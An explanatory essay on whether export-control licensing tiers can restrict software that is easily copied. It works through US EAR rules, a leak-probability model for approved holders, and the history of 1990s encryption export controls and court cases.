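# Do licensing tiers work for technologies that can be copied as software?

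## What a licensing tier is and what copying changes

An export control is a law or regulation that requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign buyer. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from adversaries. Most governments sort countries or recipients into licensing tiers, which are groups that a control treats alike. Close allies may buy without asking permission, a middle group may buy under conditions or up to a quota, and adversaries are refused. A government may also negotiate a bilateral license or agreement with one country or company, on terms outside the tiers.

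Licensing tiers developed around machines, materials and components. Software is harder to fit into them because anyone with a working copy can make another. Whether tiers can still limit who has a capability once it exists as software depends on how the software reaches its users and what the tiers are expected to achieve.

### From a list to a license

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use products, which have both civilian and military applications, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Part 738* explains. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, each with separate groups for equipment, materials, software and "technology", which roughly means the know-how behind a product. Each entry lists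 one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile proliferation. The exporter then checks a chart with a row for each country and 16 columns for the reasons. An X where the buyer's country meets one of the product's reasons for control means the sale needs a license. In March 2026, the United Kingdom had one X, Germany four and China twelve.

Many sales marked with an X on the chart still go ahead without an individual license, under a license exception. An exception is a standing permission, set out in BIS's *Part 740*, to export a controlled item if the exporter meets stated conditions. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad and controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a license unless an exception applies. The exception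 for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for items under this entry, so the exporter has to check whether another exception fits before applying for a license.

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts countries a second time, and this sorting largely determines which license exceptions exporters can use. Group A:5, which includes Britain, Germany and Japan, has the most generous access. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For chipmaking equipment and most military items, BIS closes nearly every exception to these countries, so exporters must apply for an individual license, which BIS can refuse. A country's tier can also change with the item. Israel and Taiwan, for example, are among the favored countries in Group A but also appear in Group D, whose columns mark concerns such as missile or chemical-weapons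 proliferation.

### One sale, several tests

The destination is only the first thing an exporter has to check. For example, a company in Houston might have a program that simulates flow through high-pressure pumps. Desalination plants and oil producers use it, and a designer of missile fuel systems could too, with some effort. A buyer in Abu Dhabi wants a copy, and the program's entry on the list gives a reason for control that is marked with an X for the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

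Until July 2026, the Houston company would probably have needed to apply for a license. That month, BIS moved the UAE into Group A:5, which made the country eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, a broad license exception for trusted destinations. The change widened access to exceptions but left the license requirements in place. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) contrasts this with press reports of license-free trade.

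The next check is the recipient's identity. In the UAE, unlike the other members of its group, only the government and approved companies may receive goods under the exception. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the approved list began with two Emirati entities and eight large American technology companies. If the Abu Dhabi buyer is not one of these or their subsidiaries, the Houston company must apply for a license, even though a firm across the street may get the same program under the exception.

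A buyer's tier can depend as much on where it is headquartered as on where it is located. For advanced computing items, the rule in the Federal Register (2026) admits subsidiaries of approved companies headquartered in the United States. But for advanced chips and related software and technology, BIS withholds most license exceptions from any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the entity itself is located. If the pump program were in that class, a Shanghai firm's Abu Dhabi branch would be in Shanghai's tier.

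A related test is who owns the buyer. BIS's Entity List names foreign organizations that face extra license requirements. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending those restrictions to companies that listed entities own by 50 percent or more. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that a listed company could otherwise trade through an unlisted affiliate. BIS suspended the rule two months later, after trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. For now, a listed company's half share in the Abu Dhabi buyer does not by itself subject the buyer to the list's restrictions.

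The end use can block a sale that passes every other check. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study of encryption policy, notes that an exporter may not ship even a lightly controlled item while knowing that certain countries will use it directly to produce ballistic missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Controls also apply after delivery. Under BIS's *Part 734*, sending the program on from Abu Dhabi to another country is a reexport, and changing its user or use within the UAE is a transfer. Either may need separate permission.

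The buyer's position improved because of a deal between the UAE and the United States, although neither the buyer nor the program had changed. BIS justified the UAE's promotion by citing the country's military partnership with the United States. Mondaq also links the treatment of computing items to a framework the two governments signed in May 2025, under which the UAE promised matching investments in American digital infrastructure.

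BIS's *What is a deemed export?* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ordinary ways for this to happen. The EAR treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the Houston company shows its source code, the text that programmers write and read, to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has exported that code to China. Giving the same engineer the object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export. The deemed export rule therefore covers knowledge of how a program works but not the finished program, which may be more useful.

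None of these tests applies if the Houston company publishes the software. Most unclassified software and technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it further, whether on an open website, in a library or at a conference open to all. BIS makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files ready to guide a machine tool or 3D printer in making a gun. Otherwise, the owner can take software out of the tiers by publishing it, without a license officer's approval.

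### What changes with a copy

If the Abu Dhabi buyer had ordered pumps instead, a quota of ten would have meant ten pumps in the country, because each one would have had to come from a factory. A quota of ten copies restrains only a buyer who intends to respect it, because the buyer can make an eleventh for almost nothing and without help from Houston.

A buyer who passes on a copy of a program can keep using the original, whereas one who resells a pump no longer has it. Copying therefore defeats a common way of catching violations, which is to check whether buyers still have what they bought. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes such a check for AI chips. Sellers would apply for licenses identifying the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and inspectors would compare the declared inventory with the chips on site.

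Sending a program by download is legally an export, just as shipping it in a crate is, because the EAR cover transmission "in any manner". But a download passes no customs post. BIS can revoke an exception without notice, stop a shipment on its way and order it unloaded at any port of call, but these powers are of little use against a transfer that takes minutes. The regulations have adapted to files in one respect. Sending or storing software abroad is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in a D:5 country. Handing over the password or key, knowing that this will release the software, requires the same authorization as handing over the software. For such files, the control therefore applies when someone gains the ability to use the file, rather than when it crosses a border. This is sensible, but it makes the control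 depend heavily on the conduct of whoever has the key.

Once a usable copy has been delivered, nobody can reliably recover it. The National Research Council lists the remedies a government and an exporter have against a foreign buyer who breaks the terms: prosecute in American courts, cut off further exports, ask the buyer's government for help, or sue for breach of contract. It concedes that these can be "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow". They may well deter a company that has American assets or needs more American goods, but none of them retrieves the program. Countries also change tiers. If the UAE lost its place in Group A:5, new deliveries would stop, but the copies already there would keep working and could be copied again.

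Blueprints and formulas were easy to copy long before software, and export controls have covered them for decades. Using a stolen blueprint still requires a factory, whereas a program is a finished product that needs only a suitable computer and someone able to operate it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, concludes that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects and less well on replicable software. Its evidence on software is the attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. That one episode cannot settle the question for all software, because owners release copies on different terms.

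### Four ways to distribute a program

The Houston company could publish its program or sell it on the mass market to anyone who pays. In either case, nobody selects the recipients, so there is very little a licensing tier can apply to.

It could instead give copies to a few dozen approved holders, each under a license and a contract. The tier then lasts only as long as every holder keeps its copies to itself. The more holders there are, the greater the chance of a leak, in which a working copy gets out beyond the approved holders.

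A cautious company would make each copy depend on a key, an update or a particular machine, so that a duplicate alone is useless until someone bypasses that check. The US Bureau of Industry and Security classifies a software license key the same way as the program it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing license. If the buyer is later added to the Entity List, the next renewal key falls under the new license requirement. This restores some of the ability to withdraw access that ordinary copying removes.

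Finally, the company could offer hosted access, keeping the program on its own servers, running the pump designs that customers send in and returning the results. The customer never has a copy, and the company can close an account the same day it decides to. Export law is harder to apply to this arrangement. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) notes that export authorities developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, and that with hosted AI models it is hard to say what the export is when a user abroad only receives answers.

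### What would count as working

After talking with senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that American controls on encryption were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong products and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Intelligence officials already accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would decline in the long run, so the people running the policy expected that it would not stop the spread permanently.

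Five measures cover most of what governments want from a tier and what they give up for it. Suppose that after eighteen months of the Houston program, an excluded research institute obtains a copy from one of the forty approved holders.

| Yardstick | What it measures | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Whether excluded parties lack both the program and any equivalent | Failed in month 18 |
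| Delay | Time from the program's first appearance to its availability to excluded parties | 18 months |
| Scale of use | How much excluded parties can do with it | One institute, with no updates or support |
| Visibility | Whether the government knows who has it | Forty holders known, the forty-first unknown |
| Cost | Lost sales, paperwork and friction for the licensing country and its allies | Refused sales to harmless buyers, and more if a foreign rival fills the orders |

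The results differ because they have different causes. Denial depends on the least secure of the forty holders, and the length of the delay depends on how soon that holder leaks the program. The delay is worth more when the program ages quickly. Eighteen months is a long time if a much better version appears every year, but not if the pumps of 2040 will still need the same equations. Scale depends on computers and trained staff, which a leak does not supply. Visibility depends on records, which may stay accurate for every honest holder after the leak.

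A tier can also fail without a leak. If engineers in an excluded country write an equivalent program after a year, the capability has spread even if all forty copies are safe. Foreign availability, the existence of equivalents from suppliers beyond the controlling government's reach, affects both denial and cost, because the refused buyer gets what it wanted and the Houston company loses the sale.

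Hoefer describes two positions on how much weight to give foreign availability. The first is that a government should restrict a product only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get, because otherwise the restriction burdens domestic firms and allies while denying the adversary very little. The second is that a dangerous capability is reason enough to restrict a product, because copies may have spread by the time anyone proves that the product is truly new. The main support for the second position is that an agency can refuse a license today and grant it next year, but it can't take back a file after releasing it. This argument is much weaker when equivalents are already on sale, because most of the harm that refusal was meant to prevent has already happened. To tell which situation it is in, the agency needs detailed, current knowledge of what suppliers around the world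 can offer, and Hoefer doubts that agencies have this knowledge for the most advanced AI.

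## How one leaked copy undoes a tier: the arithmetic

In the Houston example, one of forty approved holders leaked the program after eighteen months. A simple model shows that such a leak can be likely even if every holder is fairly careful. The model's inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

Suppose there are N approved holders, and each has the same probability p of leaking a working copy in a given year, whatever the others do. One holder gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

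1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, each holder's chance of leaking in a given year, is 2 percent, a single holder leaks about once in fifty years. But the chance that at least one holder leaks within a year is about 33 percent with 20 holders, 55 percent with the Houston company's 40, and 98 percent with 200. If all 200 holders halved their individual risk, the chance of a leak would still be 87 percent.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers a way to check the 2 percent guess. It uses the same expression to model how long groups of people can keep a secret, and it estimates p per person from three scandals that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about 4 in a million per year to about 250 in a million. At the lowest rate, a holder would reach 2 percent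 a year if about 4,900 of its people could leak the program, compared with about 80 people at the highest rate.

These figures are a weak guide to software. Grimes overestimated the number of people who knew each secret, which lowers his estimate of p, but he also used only secrets that came out, which raises it. He left out discovery by outsiders, so his estimates don't cover hacking. There is even less evidence on the theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a working AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases does not show that p is small.

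The risk can also grow faster than the number of holders. In one model from *Models for Managing Secrets*, the likelihood of disclosure rises with the square of the number of people who know. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, which estimates how long government secrets last, applies this to overheard conversations, because the number of possible conversations depends on the number of pairs. A thousand people in one community form 499,500 pairs, while ten isolated groups of a hundred form only 49,500 in total. For deliberate disclosure by spies, the risk rises only in proportion to the number of people. Software leaks are more like deliberate disclosure, since nobody can overhear a program. Keeping the holders apart also does little good, because each already has a complete copy.

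### Leaked software and diverted chips

Smugglers can also divert physical goods from approved buyers. If a government licenses M chips and smugglers divert a fraction d of them, the excluded party gets dM chips. With 100,000 chips and 5 percent diverted, that is 5,000 chips. Smugglers would have to divert every additional chip too, and halving the diversion rate halves the number the excluded party gets.

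One leaked copy of the software gives an excluded party the whole capability at once. A second leak adds nothing, and preventing nine leaks out of ten only delays the loss. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI and persuasion, makes a similar point by contrasting stolen model weights with stolen centrifuges.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, makes a similar argument about music, films and consumer software. It assumes that some users of any widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy, after which it spreads to everyone interested. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". But the paper considers files distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and it explicitly sets aside military and industrial secrets. With twenty named holders, a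 leak in any given year is a serious risk but far from certain.

### When the excluded party can build its own

An equivalent from the excluded party's own engineers or another supplier can also end the delay. If leaks arrive at random at an average rate of L a year, and equivalents at a rate of R, the expected delay in years until one or the other arrives is:

1 / (L + R)

The rates add because either event alone is enough to undo the tier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same rule for the ways an adversary might obtain a substitute for a restricted AI model, including theft, leaks and rival releases.

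With p at 2 percent, 200 holders produce about four leaks a year and 20 holders about 0.4. The table combines these leak rates with two assumptions about equivalents. An equivalent appears after four months on average in the first row (R = 3) and after five years in the second (R = 0.2).

| | 200 holders (L = 4) | 20 holders (L = 0.4) | No leaks (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast equivalents (R = 3) | 1.7 months | 3.5 months | 4 months |
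| Slow equivalents (R = 0.2) | 2.9 months | 20 months | 5 years |

Removing 180 of the 200 holders adds less than two months to the expected delay if equivalents come quickly, and about 17 months if they come slowly. In the quick case, no amount of tightening can push the expected delay past four months. A government therefore needs a rough idea of R before it decides how many allies to exclude.

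These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Even when the expected delay is 20 months, the excluded party has about a one in four chance of getting the capability within six months.

Equivalents can take a long time to appear. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that RAND researchers studied a collection of secret software flaws and found a 5.7 percent chance that someone else would discover a given flaw within a year. That would make R about 0.06. The collection was small and possibly unusual, and finding a flaw is a different task from writing a rival program, but the result shows that a secret about software can last for years if nobody leaks it.

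The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Defense Department, was more pessimistic about military technology. It expected others to learn classified information through "independent discovery, clandestine disclosure or other means", which covers both routes in the model. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. In the model, L + R would be 0.2 for ordinary secrets and about 1 for important ones. The difference makes sense, since rivals try harder to steal and reproduce important secrets.

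### Allies as places to leak

In the model, security inside the top tier matters as much as excluding the bottom tier. An excluded country can get the program from a careless company in a friendly country without dealing with the original seller. Trusting an ally's intentions is a poor way to judge how well its companies protect their servers.

How much delay a government loses by admitting another ally depends on how many holders there already are and how quickly equivalents appear. Suppose a newly admitted country adds ten holders. If there were 20 before and equivalents appear slowly, the expected delay falls from 20 months to 15. If equivalents appear quickly, it falls by only about six days. If there were already 200 holders, it falls by about four days even when equivalents appear slowly. So a government gains most from being selective when the group is small and rivals are far behind.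 Otherwise, excluding a friendly country means losing sales and goodwill for very little extra delay.

Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 19 careful holders each have a yearly leak risk of 0.1 percent and one careless holder has a risk of 20 percent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 21.5 percent. Perfect security at all 19 careful holders would reduce it only to 20 percent, while removing the careless holder would reduce it to about 2 percent.

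Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied a related problem in the supply of public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer considered cases in which it equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. He found that communities undersupply these goods less severely than ordinary public goods, because each person has a reason to contribute when others can't make up for their neglect. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported the theory.

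This might suggest that approved holders will look after their copies without much supervision, but the comparison holds only in part.

 

In the leak model, the holders' risks add up, so one holder's effort makes little difference in a large group. If 200 holders each have a 2 percent chance of a leak per year, a holder that made its own security perfect would lower the yearly chance of any leak by less than 0.04 percentage points. It would pay the whole cost of that security, and a company that sells nothing to the excluded country may not lose much from a leak.

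Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's idea to computer systems. When a system depends on its weakest link, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the system is for everyone, and larger groups tend to be less reliable. Varian proposes setting a fixed standard of care and holding members liable for a failure if they fell below it. For a licensing tier, this would mean writing security requirements into each license and penalizing holders that ignore them, including those in allied countries.

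### Where the assumptions fail

Leaks are unlikely to be independent. If all 200 holders keep the program on the same server software, and the only danger is a 2 percent yearly chance that someone breaks that software, the yearly chance of a leak is 2 percent, rather than the 98 percent that independent risks would give. Cutting the group to 20 would not lower that risk, but fixing the software would protect every holder. Risks also differ between holders because thieves choose their targets. A thief who can attempt five serious break-ins a year will try the five worst-defended holders, so a new holder adds a lot of risk only if it is badly defended. The risk then follows Hirshleifer's rule more closely than the simple formula.

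A thief may also keep the copy private, so a tier can still exclude others after one intelligence service has stolen the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the public release of dangerous model weights as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because a release also reaches terrorists. *Classification Duration* separately estimates the chance that whoever receives a secret passes it to an adversary, with rough values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. If one leak in four reaches a particular excluded party, the 200 holders leak to that party once a year instead of four times. When equivalents are slow to appear, that party's expected delay rises from 2.9 months to 10 months.

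Leaked copies also lose value as they age. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which the computing power used to train leading models stops growing. Stealing the weights would then save a thief the cost of training a similar model, which falls about fourfold each year. Weights that save $100 million today would save only about $6 million in two years. If approved holders receive a better version every year, one leak closes the gap between them and everyone else only until the next version, unless the same holder leaks that too.

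Falling costs also mean that R changes over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how the biggest investor reaches a capability first and others follow as training gets cheaper, while the leader moves further ahead. An equivalent is therefore less likely in the first months than a constant R implies, and more likely later.

Finally, a copy may be useless without suitable hardware, updates or know-how. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that anyone using AI to automate banned research would usually need both capable model weights and unmonitored chips. The delay then lasts until the excluded party has everything it needs, which may be long after the leak. Such requirements do little to protect the Houston company's pump program, because it runs on ordinary computers and the people who want it are already engineers.

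### Whether the delay is useful

A delay helps only if it mainly holds back adversaries. In Commey's model, withholding an AI model gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders, meaning organizations that would use the AI to protect themselves and others. In his illustrative figures, adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. The Defense Science Board similarly worried that classification might sometimes keep information from friends more effectively than from enemies. Under a licensing tier, the losers would be countries in the middle group that follow the rules and can't afford to build their own version.

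Commey also calculates the chance that a selected group finishes deploying its defenses before an adversary catches up. With no deadline, this is the defenders' rate divided by the sum of the defenders' and adversary's rates. His version leaves out leaks from the selected group, but including them makes the adversary's rate L + R. Suppose approved holders need six months on average to deploy their defenses, and equivalents are slow to appear. A group of 20 would finish first about 77 percent of the time, and a group of 200 only about 32 percent. The larger group would protect more organizations when it succeeded, so the smaller one is better only if its members include most of the likely targets or can protect the rest.

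## Published and mass-market software: the encryption controls of the 1990s

The leak model assumes a list of approved holders, which published and mass-market software lacks. American encryption controls are the fullest test of licensing tiers on this kind of software. They lasted through the Cold War and mostly ended in January 2000.

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was largely a military technology until the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method developed at IBM, for its unclassified data, and banks and other businesses began using it too. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, stood to lose sources of intelligence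 if such methods became common abroad.

### Strength as the dividing line

Until 1996, American law treated most encryption as a munition. This suited commercial software badly, as Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. An exporter needed an individual license that named the product and the customer. Approval took weeks or months, and companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. The rules also applied regardless of whether comparable products were available abroad.

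Officials needed a way to separate military encryption from civilian encryption, but a system that protects a large bank transfer will protect a military secret just as well. The government decided to classify encryption by the length of its key.

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works. In January 1997, someone broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Technology*. The table shows how long a search at that speed would take for longer keys.

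| Key length | Possible keys | Search time at the January 1997 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 26 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^23 years |

Purpose-built hardware is much faster than ordinary computers and would need far less than twenty-six years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a DES key in about 56 hours. Six months later, the same machine and a network of nearly 100,000 PCs found another in 22 hours and 15 minutes. No such machine could find a 128-bit key in a practical amount of time. Longer keys also cost software companies almost nothing, so customers saw little reason to accept short ones.

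In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on easier export for products with keys of up to 40 bits. At the time, an ordinary PC could break such a key in about a month. That was too weak to protect a company's product plans, but Diffie and Landau argue that the NSA also had reason to dislike the deal. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to determine whether an intercepted message was worth recording. When very few messages were encrypted, encryption itself marked a message as interesting, but if even a few percent of the world's traffic had been encrypted, however weakly, this sorting would have become much harder. The agency therefore had more to fear from encryption that everyone used by default than from a strong program used by a few enthusiasts.

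### Tiers for users and countries

Key length was only one of the tests. Banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could get longer keys even under the munitions rules. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and tied exports to key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. A company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to build in key recovery within that time. It had to renew its license every six months, and the government could refuse if the work had fallen behind.

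This made export licenses a way to influence product design. American law did not limit the encryption that people could use in the United States, and the administration doubted that it could get such a limit through Congress. But a company that added key recovery to win foreign sales would probably sell the same product to Americans.

The plan failed before the two years were up. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown how quickly a machine could break them. By the time DES was easy to export, many foreign customers wanted 128 bits. The main changes were:

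| Date | Main category with easier export | Users and countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved products with keys of up to 40 bits | Exceptions for banks and US-owned subsidiaries |
| December 1996 | 56 bits with a plan for key recovery, any length with key recovery in place | Some further waivers for banks and financial firms |
| Late 1998 | 56 bits without key recovery | Seven countries excluded; any strength for some industries in 42 countries |
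| January 2000 | Retail products of any strength | Seven countries excluded; government buyers needed licenses for other products |
| July 2000 | Most products of any strength | No license for the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries |

The seven excluded countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Russia and China were not among them. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold 1999), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the figure of 42 countries. The favored industries in those countries were banking, insurance, health care and electronic commerce.

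The January 2000 rule defined a retail product as one sold widely and in large volume, or given away, without customization or much support after the sale. The exporter had to submit the product for a single review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. Products made to protect communications infrastructure did not qualify. As Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, a company could now export Windows NT with strong encryption, while a custom-designed telephone switch remained under export controls.

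The line was sensible because a maker of telephone switches knows its customers, often governments or national phone companies, and sells them equipment that needs installation and support, so a license officer can judge the sale. National phone systems were also the NSA's main target. The government therefore kept its controls where it could identify the buyer and had the most intelligence to lose, and dropped most of them for software that anyone could buy in a shop.

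America's allies had followed different rules for years. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005) reports that in 1991 the Western export control group COCOM decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, including software in the public domain. Most members followed that decision, but the United States kept separate rules. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, to free mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. But each member applied the agreement as it saw fit, and in June 1999 Germany announced that it would support exports of strong encryption. Revelations about American eavesdropping on commercial communications had made European governments less willing to help the United States. A year later the European Union removed its internal controls and freed exports to close partners, which led to the American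 change of July 2000.

### How the software spread

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to protect email and released it for free in 1991. It combined published methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann said he would share the code only with other Americans. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), but it quickly spread around the world.

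US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. Reinhold thinks they couldn't establish who had exported the program. Diffie and Landau point instead to MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners so that a reader abroad could easily turn the pages back into a program. The government didn't challenge the publisher, and a case against Zimmermann would have been awkward while the same code was on sale in bookshops.

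In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code, and a floppy disk with the same code. Officials allowed the book and refused the disk. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the book had by then sold about 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas. Foreign readers without the disk could still type in the code from the book.

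Network Associates later built a business on this gap. It bought Zimmermann's firm in 1997 but couldn't export PGP, which had 128-bit keys and no key recovery. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had developed a version from a printed book, without technical help from Network Associates, and a Dutch firm sold that version under the PGP name. Network Associates believed this was legal.

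Other foreign developers needed no American code. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, 1998) lists strong encryption methods from abroad, including IDEA from Switzerland and GOST from the Soviet Union. In October 2000, the US government chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

Open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change, weakened the controls further. An American company could make an operating system exportable by leaving out encryption, but if the system was open source, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves. This would have been much harder with a product such as Windows, whose source code was secret.

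### What the courts decided

Karn lost his case in 1996, when a judge treated control of the disk's export as a political question for Congress and the president, but two other challengers had more success.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government restricted encryption programs but allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data has changed. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption method. After the government refused to let him publish it freely, he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999.

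The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the January 2000 rule was issued before they could. The rule let people post free source code online if they notified the government. The government then asked the court to declare the dispute moot, and the court agreed.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs he had written for a course on computers and the law. In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly a functional device. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but recognized that national security can justify some regulation.

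These cases made it legally risky for the government to require a license to publish source code, but they did not establish that such a requirement is always unconstitutional. The Supreme Court never considered the question, and neither appeals court gave compiled programs the same protection. The government avoided a final decision that might have limited export controls on other software by relaxing its rules.

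### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the controls tried to measure how much encryption was available outside the United States. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated a database that two of them had helped build since 1993. They posted requests on technical mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 hardware and software products from 35 foreign countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES.

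Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, partly funded the survey. Two of the survey's authors worked for a research division of Network Associates, the owner of PGP. These ties matter for the judgment that foreign and American products were of similar quality on average, because it rested on the team's experience with products it had bought or downloaded over the years. They give little reason to doubt that the products existed, since the survey lists them by name.

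The count is also a poor measure of use, because a program with fifty users counted as much as one with millions. Only about a fifth of the products were known to use methods stronger than DES. Supporters of the controls accepted that strong foreign products existed but said that few people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels indicated.

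Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They collected about 600 products through an appeal to readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter and corrections to an early draft. They found more through app stores, the code-sharing site GitHub and general searches, for a total of 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44 percent of those were free. Their count is a minimum, and they relied mostly on information on the products' websites.

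Few products from the 1999 survey were still on the 2016 list. The list also had fewer foreign products than in 1999, although encryption had become far easier to get, so the number of products is a poor measure of availability. The 2016 survey is more useful for showing what happens when a developer disappears or a country changes its laws. TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned their disk encryption program in 2014, and others in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it in separate versions. Silent Circle, which sells secure communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland.

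### Futile, or a useful delay?

Schneier and colleagues conclude from the 1999 survey that the controls did not reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. Reinhold goes further and calls the controls' futility "a simple matter of fact". As evidence, he lists websites where anyone, including a drug cartel or foreign ministry, could download strong encryption within minutes.

The opposing view rests on what most people used and on the National Research Council's finding that the controls were mainly meant to cause delay. Diffie and Landau think the controls also limited strong encryption inside the United States. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and security works best when engineers design it into a product from the start. Making two versions was expensive, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore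 sold weak encryption everywhere or left encryption out.

Both authors opposed the controls, and Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, so their view that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years carries some weight. But those forty years ended around 1990, and for most of that time encryption was specialized equipment with few civilian buyers. The policy's success in that period is therefore weak evidence about software that anyone can copy. PGP appeared at the start of the 1990s, the decade in which, by their account, the policy failed.

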